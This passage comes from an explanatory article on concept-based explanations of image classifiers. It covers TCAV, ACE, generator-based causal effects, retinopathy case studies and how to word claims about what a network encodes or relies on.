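| Training images | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Comparison without intervention | TCAV score |
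|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The decoder's estimates are close to the true effects throughout, but the estimates that start from a real image are often much too low. In one case, the estimate was close to zero when the true effect was 0.39.

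Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A TCAV score is a fraction of images and the causal effect is a difference in probability, so the two needn't agree even when both are correct. The ranking is stronger evidence, because the bars for which repainting had no effect scored 1.0, higher than the 0.96 for bars where it changed the probability by 0.39. On coloured digits, however, TCAV scores did fall along with the true effect as the researchers weakened the link between colour and digit.

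They also tested blond hair as a concept for classifiers that sort portraits by gender. They didn't know the true effect in this case, so they used a second generator, StarGAN, as the reference. The two generators gave similar results, but both could be wrong in the same way.

### The price of a generator

The method needs a generator that changes one concept at a time. Training one takes a large set of images with concept labels, while TCAV needs only a small set of example images. Changing one concept alone may also be impossible, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. A generator trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles occur together may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, which brings the confounding back.

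Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The first uses the class itself as the concept, so switching it should have a large effect. For the ten digits, their measure can reach at most about 0.2, because one probability falls from 1 to 0, another rises from 0 to 1, and the measure averages these changes over the ten classes. They got 0.152. The second check uses a meaningless label assigned at random, which should have no effect, and they got 0.003. They stress that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right, though failing one suggests it is badly wrong.

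Rahman and colleagues tested whether their generator of skin-lesion photographs could change one feature at a time. Only four of its seven controls raised the intended feature more than any other control did. The pigmentation control was one of those four, but on separate measurements it raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and blue-whitish veil by 7.2. Such side effects can also hide a classifier's real response to the intended feature. When the researchers increased the blood vessels in the images, the vessels seemed to raise the melanoma logit, but other features decreased at the same time, which lowered it again.

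Some more recent generators allow related concepts to change together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents one that lets users switch concepts on and off while most of the image stays the same, but it also preserves correlations between features. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* also models how concepts affect one another. Making a person in a portrait older then makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The resulting effect of age includes its effect through grey hair, whereas Goyal and colleagues would hold hair colour fixed. Both are valid causal effects, so a report has to specify which one it means.

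This approach requires another set of assumptions. Data alone can't determine exactly how the concepts influence one another, so someone who knows the subject has to supply that part. The published example used a language model to choose the directions of cause and effect.

### A sign of severe disease in mild cases

The diabetic retinopathy model that Kim and colleagues examined in 2018 shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. At level 4, the most severe grade, the scores matched what doctors look for. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reports high scores for laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina and new blood vessels, and a low score for venous beading, which isn't used to diagnose that level.

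The result for level 1 was puzzling because the aneurysms that indicate a higher level had a relatively high score. The doctor wanted the model to give them less weight.

This account includes three measurements: the TCAV score for level 1, the model's frequent grading of level 1 eyes as level 2, and the higher frequency of aneurysms at level 2. The claim that the aneurysms cause the errors is an inference, and a score for the level 1 logit can't confirm it or rule it out.

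Suppose a level 1 eye has a logit of 4 for level 1 and 2.5 for level 2, and that each unit of "aneurysm" adds 0.2 to the level 1 logit and 1 to the level 2 logit. After three units, the logits are 4.6 and 5.5, and the model wrongly chooses level 2. If each unit instead adds 0.1 to the level 2 logit, the logits are 4.6 and 2.8, and the aneurysms have increased the correct grade's lead from 1.5 to 1.8. The TCAV score for level 1 is 1 in both cases.

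The doctor's correction could even make the error more likely. In the case where the aneurysms cause the error, the model switches to level 2 after about 1.9 units. If someone removed the aneurysms' effect on the level 1 logit and changed nothing else, the model would switch sooner, after 1.5 units. Her request makes sense as a medical judgement about which signs should matter, but the repair would have to start with the level 2 logit. TCAV could help by scoring the aneurysms for level 2 on level 1 photographs. To establish the cause, someone would have to add or remove aneurysms in the photographs and record how the grade changes.

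In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) found a similar pattern with public data. They used 45 images with each sign and 45 without it, and balanced the other signs between the two groups, which guards against confounding. Most results matched the medical guidelines. For example, microaneurysms scored highest at level 1, where they should be the only abnormality. At level 2, however, abnormal small vessels in the retina scored highest, although doctors mainly associate them with level 3.

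Their two reasons are that several level 2 photographs did show such vessels and that the model had graded several level 3 eyes as level 2. The link between score and errors is more direct here than in the 2018 case, because a sign that raises the level 2 logit could well make the model grade level 3 eyes as level 2. The link is still an inference, since the TCAV score came from level 2 photographs and the errors occurred on level 3 ones.

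### What the scores leave out

Neither TCAV nor ACE shows how concepts combine. Suppose a network's "police van" logit depends on the strength of the lettering, $L$, and of the van's shape, $V$, both of which are positive. The logit could be $4(L + V)$ in one network, where each concept helps separately, and $4LV$ in another, where neither helps without the other. Raising either concept raises the logit in both networks, so all the TCAV scores are 1. If $L$ and $V$ are both 1, removing the lettering also lowers the logit by 4 in both networks, from 8 to 4 in the first and from 4 to 0 in the second. To tell the networks apart, an analyst has to change the concepts both separately and together, as *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* allows.

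The scores also don't show the order in which the network computes concepts. If an analyst can read "wheel" from an early layer and "van" only from a later one, the network may have built its representation of vans from its representation of wheels, or computed the two separately. An analyst could test this by changing "wheel" in the early layer and checking whether "van" changes in the later one.

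Finally, a class score doesn't explain why the network classified one image as it did. TCAV computes a sensitivity for each photograph, but this measures the effect of adding slightly more of the concept, not the contribution of what is already there. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* explains a single prediction by how likely it would have been to change if a concept had been different. In one example, a classifier labelled portraits of two people as young. Adding glasses changed neither label, but giving the man grey hair changed his.

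Another option is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts and then computes the class from that list alone. Storås and Sundgaard trained one on six signs of retinopathy. It graded one level 4 eye as level 3 because it had missed the new blood vessels, and correcting that prediction corrected the grade. This is close to what the doctor in 2018 asked for. But such a model replaces the original classifier instead of explaining it, and it needs concept labels for all its training images. On the same test set, the bottleneck model graded 55% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for the ordinary network, which had far more training data.

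Deliberately altered inputs can also shift TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues altered noise and a non-zebra photograph so that a network classified them as zebras, and the distributions of scores differed from those for real zebras.

### How to word the result

A careful report matches its verb to the measurement. "Encodes" needs accuracy on unseen images, "is sensitive to" needs a TCAV score that stands out from chance, and "relies on" needs a change in the image that changes the prediction. It also names the layer, the examples and the comparison images, because the score can change with each of them. With invented numbers, a TCAV result might read:

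> At layer mixed_8 of Inception-V3, a small step from plain textures towards striped ones raised the zebra logit in 90% of 200 zebra photographs. Steps towards random photographs, tested with forty different folders, raised it in 31% to 68% of the zebra photographs, and a step towards a second folder of striped textures raised it in 87%. We did not measure the size of the effect or test whether removing the stripes from a photograph changes the prediction.

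A report on ACE also has to explain where the concept's name came from, and that the patches came from the class itself:

ACE returned 18 groups of patches from 50 basketball photographs. Two people separately labelled one group "jersey", though many of its patches also show bare arms. Moving the activations at layer mixed_8 slightly towards those of these patches raised the basketball logit in 85% of 200 other basketball photographs. Some of this effect may come from the arms or from other features of basketball photographs. The network may also respond to things that ACE did not find.

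If the network also classifies images stitched together from jersey patches as "basketball", the report can add that these patches are sufficient for that prediction on a blank background. To claim that the network relies on jerseys in ordinary photographs, the analyst would have to replace the jerseys with plain shirts, leave everything else unchanged, and report how often the prediction changed.
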